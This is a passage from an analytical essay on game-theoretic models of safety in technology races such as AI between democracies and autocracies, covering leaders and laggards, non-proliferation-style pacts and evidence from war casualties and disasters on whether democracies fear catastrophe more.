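With shared disasters and an enmity of 0.5, losing is worth 0.5 × s_j, which falls as the rival becomes more careless. With private disasters, the effect of carelessness depends on how much the democracy values its rival's accident. If the rival recovers and gets the technology anyway, its victory is worth 0.5 with or without an accident, so its carelessness doesn't change the value of losing. If the accident destroys the rival's programme and lets the democracy finish its own work without racing, the accident might be worth 1, as much as the democracy's own safe victory. In that case, losing becomes better as the rival becomes more careless.

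The table gives the safety levels for the same three pairs under each assumption.

| Kind of disaster | Two democracies | Two autocracies | Democracy against autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.40 each | 0.30 each | 0.35 against 0.34 |
| Private, and the rival recovers | 0.70 each | 0.53 each | 0.66 against 0.60 |
| Private, and the rival's programme ends | 0.80 each | 0.72 each | 0.79 against 0.74 |

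States choose much more safety when disasters are private, because they have less to fear from coming second if the winner's accident cannot reach them. The democracy also reacts less to an autocracy. At even odds, if its rival cuts safety slightly, the democracy cuts its own by three quarters as much when disasters are shared, half as much when they are private and the rival recovers, and a quarter as much when an accident would end the rival's programme. In the last case, replacing a democratic rival with an autocracy lowers the democracy's safety level only from 0.80 to 0.79.

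Even there, the democracy cuts safety a little, because the careless rival is faster, and with even odds that matters more than the chance that it will ruin itself. But a democracy that is unlikely to win responds to a more careless rival by becoming more careful. If a rival's accident is worth 1 to it and enmity is 0.5, this happens when its chance of winning is below one in three. Its best hope is that the rival ruins itself, and it wants its own programme intact if that happens.

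So the claim that democracies cut safety when they face autocracies is strongest for technologies whose accidents cross borders. It is weaker for accidents that harm only the country where they happen. Democracies may even increase safety in that case, although the autocracy still chooses less safety than the democracy in the examples above. A government that cites a rival's recklessness as a reason to hurry should say which kind of accident it means.

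### A rival whose attitude is unknown

A democracy can react to an autocracy's attitude only if it has some idea what that attitude is. The article's three information scenarios concern capability and do not specify how much a state knows about its rival's disaster value. A government can easily find out whether its rival holds elections, but it is harder to know how much a particular ruler would mind an accident.

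Suppose each state knows its own disaster value but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be 0 or 0.25. Capabilities are equal and public, and decisiveness and enmity are as before. A state with a disaster value of 0 then chooses a safety level of 0.36 against every rival, and a state with 0.25 chooses 0.33. The careful state can't tell which rivals are careless, so it can't reduce its safety only against them and treats every rival as possibly careless.

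Two careful states are worse off when neither knows the other's attitude. If they could recognise each other, they would choose 0.40 and the chance of disaster would be 60%, but because they can't, it is 64%. For two careless states, the chance falls from 70% to 67%, because each thinks its rival may be cautious. The danger is therefore spread more evenly, but the average over all possible pairs is 65.5%, almost the same as when attitudes are known.

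Democracies may therefore benefit from convincing each other that they are careful, for instance by publishing their safety rules and letting foreign inspectors see how they apply them. Careless states would also like to look careful, because a rival that can identify them will cut its own safety in response. So a state's announcement that it is careful should not persuade anyone on its own.

### Leaving the race, or slowing down in public

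In the model, both states must compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some states may do best to stay out, and note that most countries have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Letting the democracy leave the race changes its position a great deal.

A state with no competitor has no reason to cut safety. If the democracy leaves the race and the autocracy notices, the autocracy chooses full safety, wins, and causes no disaster. This outcome is worth 1 − η to the democracy, or 0.5 in the example, compared with 0.25 for racing. Leaving is also better than racing for the autocracy, by 0.50 to 0.43, but each state would prefer that the other leave, since a state left alone in the race gets the full value of 1. The model doesn't determine which state would leave, though the democracy gains more by leaving than the autocracy does.

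When coming second is worse, only the democracy has a reason to leave the race. At an enmity of 0.7, racing is worth 0.15 to the democracy and 0.35 to the autocracy, while leaving is worth 0.30 to either. The autocracy races whatever the democracy does, and the democracy is better off conceding. Regime type then determines which state races, and the democracy doesn't have to react to the autocracy's safety level because it has already left.

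Leaving the race benefits a state only because its rival sees it leave and raises its own safety level. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the democracy stops work without the autocracy knowing, so the autocracy keeps its safety level at 0.34. The democracy then gets only half of 0.34, or 0.17, less than it could expect from racing. Conceding might also be politically impossible for an elected ruler, or too dangerous if the rival would use its victory to demand more. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a way to make conceding more attractive. The weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the stronger one shares other technical discoveries. They find that such pacts can sometimes be self-enforcing.

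If the democracy can choose its safety level first and publicly commit to it, it can induce the autocracy to be safer too, because an autocracy's best response is to raise its safety when its rival does. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that both states choose at the same time. In the example, if the democracy committed to a level of 0.40 instead of 0.35, the autocracy would go up from 0.34 to 0.37 and the democracy's expected value would rise from 0.25 to 0.28. The democracy does best by committing to full safety. The autocracy then chooses 0.86, the chance of disaster falls from 66% to 12%, and the democracy's expected value rises to 0.54, even though it wins only 19% of the time.

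The autocracy also gains by its own valuation, so it would want the commitment to be real. But it would have reason to doubt it, because once the autocracy had settled on a safety level of 0.86, the democracy would do better by secretly cutting its own to 0.77. The commitment would therefore influence the autocracy only if the autocracy could check that the democracy was keeping it.

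## When the less cautious state is behind, and when it is ahead

Most races have a *leader*, the state with more capability, and a *laggard*, the state with less. If the laggard fears disaster less than the leader does, its attempt to catch up puts pressure on the leader. A leader that fears disaster less than the laggard has little reason to hurry when it is well ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give exact formulas for unequal states that know each other's capabilities only in an extreme case, a fully decisive race, where the better performer always wins. If the Greek letter Δ (delta) stands for the gap between the two capabilities, the leader's safety level is

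Δ / η

up to the ceiling of full safety, and the laggard's is 1 − η times the leader's.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard chooses 0.2. The leader starts 0.2 ahead and gives up 0.2 more speed for safety, so it wins only narrowly. The laggard could overtake by cutting its safety to just below 0.2, but winning at that level would be worth no more than 0.2 to it. Losing to a leader at 0.4 is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so the laggard has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would do so because losing would be worth only 0.25. The leader's highest safety level that gives the laggard no reason to overtake is therefore 0.4.

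### The laggard's attitude sets the leader's safety

The leader's own attitude to disaster plays no part in that reasoning. Whatever its regime, it takes as much safety as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the two states have different disaster values, the enmity in the formula therefore becomes the laggard's effective enmity, ε:

leader's safety level = Δ / ε of the laggard.

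The laggard's level is 1 − ε times the leader's. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not publish this version, but it follows from their pay-offs, and the best-response formula gives the same result as m grows.

Suppose again that the disaster value is 0 for a democracy and 0.25 for an autocracy, so their effective enmities are 0.5 and 0.67. With a gap of 0.2, a leader chooses a safety level of 0.40 if a democracy is behind it and 0.30 if an autocracy is. The table compares this with a race in which m is 10 and the laggard still wins about three times in ten.

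| Leader | Laggard | Leader's safety, fully decisive race | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, m = 10 | Laggard's safety, m = 10 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | 0.40 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 51% |
| Autocracy | Democracy | 0.40 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 54% |
| Democracy | Autocracy | 0.30 | 70% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 61% |
| Autocracy | Autocracy | 0.30 | 70% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 63% |

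Once luck plays a part, the leader's regime matters too, but much less than the laggard's. At m = 10, replacing a democratic leader with an autocratic one adds two or three percentage points to the chance of disaster, while making the same change to the laggard adds nine or ten.

A race between a democracy and an autocracy is thus safer, for a given gap, when the autocracy is ahead. This is awkward for anyone who wants the cautious state in front, and the democracy would still rather lead. In the fully decisive race, it expects 0.30 if it leads and 0.20 if it trails, because winning a more dangerous race is worth more to it than losing a safer one. The chance of disaster also doesn't include what the winner does with the technology afterwards. People who fear an autocracy's victory because of how it would use the technology are making a claim about enmity, which is consistent with everything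 in the table.

### A laggard that acts early

In the fully decisive game, the laggard always loses, and neither state can use the technology before the race ends. A real laggard can sometimes deploy what it has before fully understanding it.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study that option in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The full paper is a preliminary draft, but the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has published a summary of its findings. The model runs over many periods, and each state's technical knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides. Waiting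 makes the technology safer, but the rival may win in the meantime.

When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. When the rivals are very hostile, the laggard is most dangerous when it is behind but close enough to have a real chance, because it then skimps on safety and uses the technology anyway. If it catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

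A much simpler calculation shows why, and where regime type might enter. Suppose that the leader will win safely if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability q. Otherwise nothing happens and the leader wins after all. Deploying is the better choice for the laggard when

q / (p + q) < ε.

The left-hand side is the share of disasters among the cases where deploying changes the outcome. Effective enmity is the highest chance of disaster that a ruler would accept to avoid losing, so the laggard gambles whenever the share is below its ruler's effective enmity. The table assumes that deploying now carries a 30% chance of disaster.

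| Chance of winning by deploying now | Disasters as a share of the cases that change the outcome | Democracy (ε = 0.5) | Autocracy (ε = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | Waits | Waits |
| 20% | 60% | Waits | Deploys |
| 40% | 43% | Deploys | Deploys |

A very weak laggard waits under either system, and a strong one gambles under either. Regime type makes a difference only in between.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* has no result for states that differ in caution, because its model is symmetric. Both states have the same enmity, suffer equally from a disaster, and would act the same way in the same position. If only the laggard had a higher effective enmity, it would plausibly start to gamble while further behind. The leader, expecting this, would have more reason to deploy early, since winning the race also ends the danger from the laggard. If only the leader had a higher effective enmity,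 less would change, because a state that expects to win by waiting gains little from a gamble. That agrees with the fully decisive formula, but it remains a guess until someone solves the asymmetric version of the model.

### Changing the gap

The obvious remedy for a capable and careless laggard is a larger lead. In the fully decisive race, the leader can choose full safety once its lead is as large as the laggard's effective enmity, which is 0.5 for a democracy and 0.67 for an autocracy. A state therefore needs a lead a third larger to be equally safe when the laggard is an autocracy, which bears on safety arguments for a democratic lead in AI.

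How the leader gets further ahead also matters. Suppose it widens its lead over an autocracy from 0.20 to 0.25 by cutting off the autocracy's supplies. The leader's safety level would rise from 0.30 to 0.375 if nothing else changed. But the autocracy may resent this, or conclude that the leader means to use a victory against it. If that raises the autocracy's enmity from 0.5 to above 0.625, the leader chooses less safety than before.

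The opposite remedy is to help the laggard catch up, and the two models give different results for it. In the fully decisive race, closing the gap is the worst outcome, since two equal rivals choose no safety at all. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, closing it can reduce the risk if hostility is high and the laggard is already capable enough to gamble. The results differ because being behind means something different in each model. In the fully decisive race, the laggard is slower but could make the technology as safe as the leader could by going slower still. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it also knows less about how to avoid accidents, and catching up gives it that knowledge. An outsider who wanted to help a laggard would have to know which description fits and how close the laggard is to being able to act, because partial help could turn a laggard that had given up into one that gambles.

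In both models, the race is safer when defeat is easier to bear. If the leader could convince an autocracy that losing would leave it worse off by 0.3 instead of 0.5, for instance by promising it a share of the benefits, the autocracy's effective enmity would fall from 0.67 to 0.4. With the gap still at 0.2, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the autocracy would have to believe the promise, and a state that has just won a decisive advantage could easily break it.

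### Sharing safety knowledge

In the fully decisive race, teaching the laggard how to avoid accidents makes disaster more likely, even if the leader means to leave the capability gap alone, because a state can trade safety for speed. Suppose the leader's advice gives an autocratic laggard an extra 0.05 of safety without slowing it down. The laggard can cut its own precautions by the same amount and go faster, so the advice helps it exactly as much as an extra 0.05 of capability would. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls from 0.30 to 0.225, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 78%.

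*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a related problem called *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks when something makes those risks smaller, as drivers might speed up on a better road. If the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer helps less than expected and can even do harm.

The laggards in the table illustrate this. With a 20% chance of winning and a 30% chance of disaster, the democracy waits and the autocracy deploys. If better safety research halves the chance of disaster to 15%, the autocracy keeps deploying and the danger it creates falls by half. But disasters now make up only 43% of the cases that change the outcome, so the democracy starts deploying too, and the danger it creates rises from zero to 15%. Safety help may therefore do the most good when it goes to a rival that is already taking the risk, even though that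 is the rival a government would least like to help.

The history of nuclear weapons contains some real cases, such as the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without a secret code. A state has an interest in its enemy having good locks, because it would be the target of an unauthorised launch. A lock also does little to help the enemy build bombs faster, so the enemy cannot easily use it to gain an advantage in the race.

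Even so, such help has been hard to arrange. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals. Ding argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a conversation, but with complex devices, engineers have to explain the know-how to each other in detail, which usually requires trust they have already built. On this account, a shared fear of accidents is not enough to make rivals cooperate. Ding's argument also suggests that regime type can't fully explain when countries help each other, since the same democracy may help one autocracy and refuse another.

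RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. RAND's analysts also worry that helping China make its AI safer would help make it better. They suggest it may be wiser to discuss how each side manages risk and reports incidents than to discuss technical matters. This would be sensible if technical advice on AI safety can also speed up AI development, but it means giving up the help that might reduce accidents most.

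Expert contacts of this sort can survive for a while without much official support. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a programme between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020. It built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists and covered subjects such as keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, a danger that did not threaten either country's position against the other. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official American and Chinese engagement on the subject. NTI still brings together experts from the two countries, most recently in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier. If Ding is right, losing these contacts would make later technical cooperation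 harder, even if both governments wanted it.

### Paying the laggard to stay out

In the fully decisive race the laggard never wins, so it seems better off leaving. If a democracy leads an autocracy by 0.2 and both race, the democracy expects 0.30 and the autocracy, by its own valuation, about 0.33. If the autocracy left, the democracy could choose full safety, and the democracy would get 1 and the autocracy 0.50. But a leader at full safety is slow, so an autocracy that only pretended to leave could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.8 and expect about 0.85.

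*The IAEA Solution* proposes a pact that avoids this problem. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. In the model by Stafford and Trager, two states accumulate discoveries that are useful in themselves, and one of these may turn out to be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader gives it an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

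Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology with the laggard can work where cash would fail. If the leader only paid the laggard, the gap would grow until the laggard was too far behind to be a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard strong enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. This argument favours sharing technology over paying compensation when progress is fast and the breakthrough is a long way off.

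When the final prize is large and ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, a pact is possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is too small, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is too large, the leader has little to fear from the laggard and keeps its discoveries to itself. Raising the value of the final prize can make agreement easier, because the leader then has more to lose in a race. Stafford and Trager also find that a pact can sometimes hold even if one side cannot observe whether the other is keeping to it, though they test this for only one side at a time.

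Their model, too, treats the two states as equally afraid of accidents. If their fears could differ, an agreement would probably be easiest to reach between a cautious leader and a cautious laggard. A leader that greatly fears accidents gains more from stopping the laggard's research, so it should be willing to share more. A laggard that doesn't mind accidents loses less by returning to the race, so it would need a better offer to stay out. When an autocracy is behind a democracy, which is the more dangerous of the two mixed races, the leader would therefore be eager for an agreement but the laggard would be hard to satisfy.

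Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained a right to help with peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union originally proposed only to restrict the spread of weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and the superpowers then agreed to add guarantees on civilian technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

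It is hard to say how much of that restraint resulted from the bargain. Some states also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but also that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, another paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, describes a robust debate over whether the arrangement has done more harm than good.

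It is also hard to tell from the treaty what size of gap allows such bargains to work. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it as an example of a large, visible gap, which they say is why countries such as Argentina and Brazil did not think a race worth the risk. Stafford and Trager stress that several countries were close enough to a bomb to demand something in return for giving it up. Both descriptions may be true of different members. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention North Korea as an exception because it began a weapons programme despite being far behind. They attribute this to its enmity and do not mention its attitude to accidents.

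## Whether democracies fear disasters more

The model's predictions about regime type all depend on the assumption that democracies have lower disaster values than autocracies. Emery-Xu and colleagues base this assumption on an analogy with war, for which they cite only Erik Gartzke's article *Democracy and the Preparation for War* (2001).

Gartzke's article is about what states do before a war starts. *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, 2011) cites it to support the idea that democratic armies may rely more on equipment and less on soldiers than autocratic ones do. A government would plausibly buy machines to do soldiers' work if it hated losing soldiers, but also if it simply found them expensive.

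Rich countries are more often democracies, so a link between democracy and well-equipped armies could come from wealth or from a shortage of cheap labour. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 a year and replaces ten soldiers. In a rich country where a soldier costs $100,000 a year, the machine saves $500,000. In a poor country where a soldier costs $10,000, it costs $400,000 more than the soldiers. The rich country buys the machine and the poor country doesn't, even if neither government considers deaths. The link is evidence about attitudes only if it holds among countries with similar wealth and a similar supply of cheap labour.

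Wealth also seems to affect how many people die in war. In the working paper *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, Gartzke (2023) found in three data sets that battle deaths fall as countries develop economically. They fall for the developed countries' opponents too, which is hard to explain by a wish to protect one's own soldiers. He argues that rich countries fight less often over territory and more often over how another state behaves or who governs it. They can buy oil or minerals more cheaply than they can conquer and occupy the land, and wars over territory tend to be the deadliest.

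If Gartzke is right, rich democracies have low losses partly because of the wars they get into, so those losses are weaker evidence of how carefully they fight. He makes an exception for policy conflicts of fundamental importance, such as the two world wars, where he expects clashes between developed countries to be especially bloody. A race for a technology that could upset the balance of power is more like these conflicts than like the wars rich democracies usually fight.

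### Battle deaths

*Bear Any Burden?* by Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010) provides the most direct support for the assumption. They compared deaths in wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer soldiers and civilians. They argue that democratic leaders are under strong pressure to limit the loss of life in war because they must answer to their citizens. In their account, democracies do this mainly by building up greater military capability during a war, joining stronger coalitions, choosing battlefield strategies that lead to fewer deaths, and fighting in places that do not border their own territory.

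Only the choice of strategy looks much like giving up speed for safety. Greater military capability corresponds to x in the race model, and a state can have a high x without minding a disaster more than its rival does. Strong allies help in the same way. Fighting far from home protects a country's civilians, but a government can't move a shared disaster elsewhere. So even if accountability explains all of the difference in war deaths, much of that difference comes from methods that would not help in a race.

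Horowitz and colleagues covered a longer period and found less. They assembled 309 cases, each of one country in one war or campaign between 1816 and 2001. They compared the number of deaths according to how the country recruited its soldiers, whether it attacked or was attacked, and how democratic it was on the Polity scale, shifted to run from 0 to 20.

Horowitz and colleagues find that recruitment matters most in their simplest statistical model. The coefficients imply that conscript armies suffer about 2.3 times as many deaths as volunteer armies. The researchers attribute this to the price of soldiers. A state that relies on volunteers must spend a lot to enlist each soldier and to replace the dead. A state that can conscript pays less than the market price, and the researchers argue that governments waste what they take cheaply. They quote a 2003 speech in which Paul Wolfowitz, then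 the American deputy secretary of defence, said that a volunteer force had made the Pentagon treat people as scarce and expensive.

The effect of regime type in the same model is large but very uncertain. Moving from the most autocratic score to the most democratic halves the number of deaths, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 82% fewer deaths to 39% more. The estimate also varies greatly between versions of the model. When Horowitz and colleagues add measures of wealth and technology and mark the wars in which a state's survival was at stake, the difference shrinks to about 13% and is far from statistically significant. The smaller sample may explain some of the change, since this version has only 151 cases and the simplest has 220. Another version allows for the possibility that the same circumstances lead a state both to conscript and to lose many soldiers. In that version, the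 difference is about 82% and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

All three estimates favour democracies, but the size of the difference is almost completely uncertain, partly because a few wars were enormous. The median loss was about 1,800 people per army, while the average was about 119,000.

The table shows how many deaths another version of the model predicts for each kind of army, first without outliers (armies with exceptionally heavy losses) and then with all the data.

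| Kind of army | Democracy, no outliers | Autocracy, no outliers | Democracy, all data | Autocracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, attacking | 11,080 | 5,542 | 74,501 | 38,647 |
| Volunteers, under attack | 6,480 | 19,638 | 44,806 | 152,683 |
| Conscripts, attacking | 16,596 | 32,129 | 67,466 | 178,749 |
| Conscripts, under attack | 156,166 | 36,505 | 215,477 | 299,422 |

Horowitz and colleagues highlight the bottom row, where, without outliers, a democracy that conscripts its soldiers and comes under attack loses more than four times as many people as an autocracy in the same position. They read this as evidence that democracies will accept very heavy losses when they have to. With all the data, however, the democracy loses fewer people than the autocracy, so the result depends on which armies the calculation includes. The rows for volunteers rest on very few cases, with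 only 14 volunteer armies from autocracies. Horowitz and colleagues also warn against overemphasizing these simulated numbers.

Their more general point about survival is still persuasive. Belgium lost about 27,000 people in the Second World War and the Netherlands about 56,000, although neither had much hope of stopping the German army. Every American death in that war also counts as a death suffered by a conscripting democracy under attack. Across all wars, Horowitz and colleagues find that democracies behave more like autocracies when their sovereignty or autonomy is in danger. The statistical evidence is again weak, since the effect is significant only at the 10% level.

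Researchers who study American voters have had a similar argument. As Horowitz and colleagues recount it, John Mueller linked rising casualties in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq to falling public support. Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi replied that support depends less on deaths than on whether the war seems to be succeeding. If voters tolerate losses when they expect to win or believe defeat would be disastrous, their caution would restrain a government least in a close race for a decisive technology. In the race model, every state becomes less careful as enmity rises. The evidence from wars of survival suggests that the difference between democracies and autocracies may also shrink as this happens.

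### What a death toll measures

A government may report few deaths because it cares a great deal about losses, because it is good at preventing them, or because it leaves them out of its statistics. The disaster value is meant to capture only how much the government cares about losses. Horowitz and colleagues say they cannot measure aversion to casualties directly, and neither can anyone who works from death tolls.

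A small change to the race model shows how easily skill can pass for caring. Until now, each unit of safety has cost a state one unit of speed. Suppose that it costs t units instead, and that t is below 1 for a state whose engineers are good at making things safe without slowing down. For two equal rivals with effective enmity ε, the best-response calculation then gives

s = 2 / (t × m × ε).

In the earlier examples, where t was 1, two autocracies with a disaster value of 0.25 chose a safety level of 0.30 when decisiveness was 10 and enmity was 0.5. If t falls to 0.75 for both, they choose 0.40, the same level as two democracies with a disaster value of 0 and ordinary engineers. Anyone who had only the accident records would conclude that these autocracies feared disaster as much as the democracies did. If democracies are richer and have better engineers, they will have fewer accidents than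 autocracies even if their rulers care no more about accidents. Someone could then also wrongly conclude from the records that democracies fear disaster more.

Underreporting makes autocracies look safer than they are. Imagine two countries of the same size, where accidents kill 600 people a year in the democracy and 900 in the autocracy. If the democracy reports every death and the autocracy reports two thirds of them, both publish a figure of 600. A study that finds fewer recorded deaths in democracies may therefore understate the true difference. But it may also overstate the difference in attitudes to disasters, since some of the gap in deaths comes from wealth and skill, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

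Better evidence of how much governments care about disasters would come from decisions in which they knowingly gave something up to avoid a loss, such as postponing a test, paying for a second containment wall or cancelling a promising design. These are harder to count than deaths, and most leave no trace outside government files. Researchers could also follow one country through a change of regime, when its engineers and income stay much the same for a few years.

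### Accidents and natural disasters

Peacetime deaths are closer to what the model describes, because the government's main decision is how much to spend on precautions. Democracies generally have lower child death rates. A global comparison covering 1962 to 2002 found 17 fewer infant deaths per thousand in democracies than in authoritarian countries. This suggests that democratic governments do more to keep ordinary people alive, or are better at it. But infant deaths are frequent and predictable, and a government can reduce them steadily with clinics and clean water.

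In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), Matthew Kahn compared countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Earthquakes are a useful test because governments don't control whether they happen, so differences in death tolls have more to do with building codes, warnings and rescue services than with which risks a country chose to take.

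Kahn's comparison has two limits when applied to the race model. First, it cannot easily separate a government's will to protect people from its capacity to do so, since a well-run state is better at enforcing building codes however much its ruler cares about safety. Second, preparing for an earthquake costs money but does not help a rival, so the comparison tests how much governments care about safety when they have only money to lose. In a technology race, taking precautions may also let the other side win.

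Coal mining in China shows that officials can have strong reasons to prevent deaths without facing an election. Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety* studies the connection between coal-mine deaths and the careers of local officials, who compete with one another for promotion. Officials whose superiors hold deaths against them have something to lose from an unsafe mine, much as elected mayors do, though they also have a reason to conceal deaths. An autocracy can thus be careful about a particular hazard if its leaders decide that it should be.

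Caution in autocracies therefore has a different source from caution in democracies. Promotion rules make local officials care about deaths because their superiors already do, but they cannot make the superiors care. If the ruler decides that speed matters more, the same rules will reward officials for speed, and caution may disappear throughout the system at once. In a democracy, some of the pressure for caution comes from the public, and a ruler has less power to remove it, at least for hazards the public knows about. National programmes to build powerful new weapons are usually under the ruler's direct control, and voters may not know they exist. In that case, neither the promotion system nor the electorate puts much pressure on the programmes to be cautious.

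Large technological accidents would be the most relevant evidence, but they are too rare to show whether democracies fear disasters more. The three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations were at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Two of the three were in democracies, but this proves nothing because democracies also ran many of the world's reactors.

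Serious reactor accidents are far too rare to show whether regime type affects safety. Suppose that autocracies had twice as many accidents per reactor as democracies, and that each group ran half of the reactors. Two in three accidents would then happen in autocracies, compared with one in two if regime type made no difference. A researcher would need about 70 accidents to have a four in five chance of telling these two possibilities apart by the usual statistical standard. Minor incidents are common enough to provide that many cases, but they are also the easiest for a government to leave unreported, and care over small faults may not mean care over large ones.

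### From soldiers to a rare catastrophe

Even if democracies were clearly more careful with soldiers' lives, there are several reasons to doubt that they would also be more careful about a catastrophe that has never happened.

In a long war, soldiers die every week. Newspapers print the numbers, families complain, and a government can see its support fall in time to change its strategy. A technology that might cause a disaster provides no such feedback. If a programme carries a 1% chance of disaster each year, a leader will get through a four-year term without one 96% of the time. Voters who judge by results will see only that the programme went quickly and nothing went wrong, so they will have no reason to prefer a leader who slowed it down. Voters make democracies careful in war by punishing losses after they occur, which is too late if a disaster is large enough to end the race or cause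 much wider destruction. Elections would produce caution about such a technology only if voters punished leaders for taking the risk, and to do that voters would have to know about the risk and believe the experts who describe it.

Voters may also not punish leaders for losing wars as reliably as the argument requires. *The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* reports that recent research has concluded that fighting or losing a war does no more political harm to democratic leaders than to dictators. The article argues instead that democratic leaders suffer from the mobilisation that war requires, since this raises military spending and often lowers social spending. If they fear this, they might be reluctant to start an expensive technology programme, but they would have no special reason to run it safely. They might even be tempted to spend less on safety measures,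 which take money as well as time.

Democracies also protect their soldiers largely by spending money and using machines. According to Caverley's *Democratic Militarism*, war in wealthy democracies once meant mobilising society but is now largely a matter of raising funds. A country that protects its soldiers this way needs better technology than its enemies, so its dislike of casualties gives it a reason to want the next weapon first. In the model, the same dislike of casualties that lowers a democracy's disaster value may also raise its enmity, because coming second would mean fighting future wars with more of its own people and at a greater disadvantage. The two effects on its safety level could cancel out.

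Evidence from wars suggests that democratic governments protect the people who can vote for them and may do much less for anyone else. Valentino and colleagues found that democracies suffered lower losses on their own side. *Restraint or Propellant?*, which covers civilians killed by states in wars from 1900 to 2003, finds that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more civilians when they were fighting wars of attrition.

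This selfishness matters little when a disaster would harm everyone. The disaster value includes only a state's own losses, but a government that takes precautions to save its own citizens from a worldwide plague will protect foreigners as well. The selfishness becomes a problem when an accident would do most of its damage abroad, or in a remote territory whose inhabitants have little political influence. A state's care for its own soldiers is no evidence of how it would treat those risks, which may be the ones a state rushing its programme is most willing to take.

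Democracies may nonetheless have reason to fear disasters more. A catastrophe at home would kill large numbers of voters and their families, so it threatens far more of the public than the deaths of soldiers in a distant war. Democracies also allow scientists and journalists to raise the alarm before anything has gone wrong, and public fear of a technology can exceed what experts think reasonable. A government facing frightened voters may be more cautious about a rare disaster than about ordinary casualties, which the public has learned to expect. This would help only with dangers that people can picture and that the government has not kept secret.

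### The size of the difference

On balance, this evidence leans towards the assumption that democracies fear disasters more. Democracies have tended to lose fewer of their own people in wars and natural disasters, and the true gap may be larger because autocracies may underreport their deaths. There is no comparable evidence that democracies lose more. But wealth, state capacity and the choice of which wars to fight could each explain some of the gap, and no one has isolated how much of it, if any, comes from a greater fear of disasters.

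In the earlier examples, with disaster values of 0 for democracies and 0.25 for autocracies, disasters were about 14% rarer between two democracies than between two autocracies. If battlefield estimates carried over directly, which is a generous assumption, the simplest model by Horowitz and colleagues would be compatible with a difference of that size, no difference, or one several times larger. Its central estimate is that the number of deaths halves. To match that, a democracy would need a disaster value of about −0.63 if the autocracy's stayed at 0.25. The democracy would then mind a disaster more than twice as much as its rival does, and nothing in the evidence on accidents requires a gap that wide.

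It is more reasonable to start by assuming a small gap between democracies and autocracies, and a smaller one still in races where both sides believe their survival is at stake. Differences within each kind of regime could easily be larger. Among armies, the method of recruitment predicted deaths more reliably than the type of government did. Horowitz and colleagues explain this by saying that states are careless with whatever they do not have to pay for, and the same reasoning applies to laboratories. A government that must fully compensate the people its accidents harm has a reason to be careful, whether or not it is democratic. If it can endanger them without having to pay, elections may be a weak substitute for that incentive.

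## Why some democracies may take more risk and some autocracies less

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states have the same level of enmity. Research on how rulers keep power suggests that enmity also varies with regime type, though not always in the same direction.

### Rulers who need a victory

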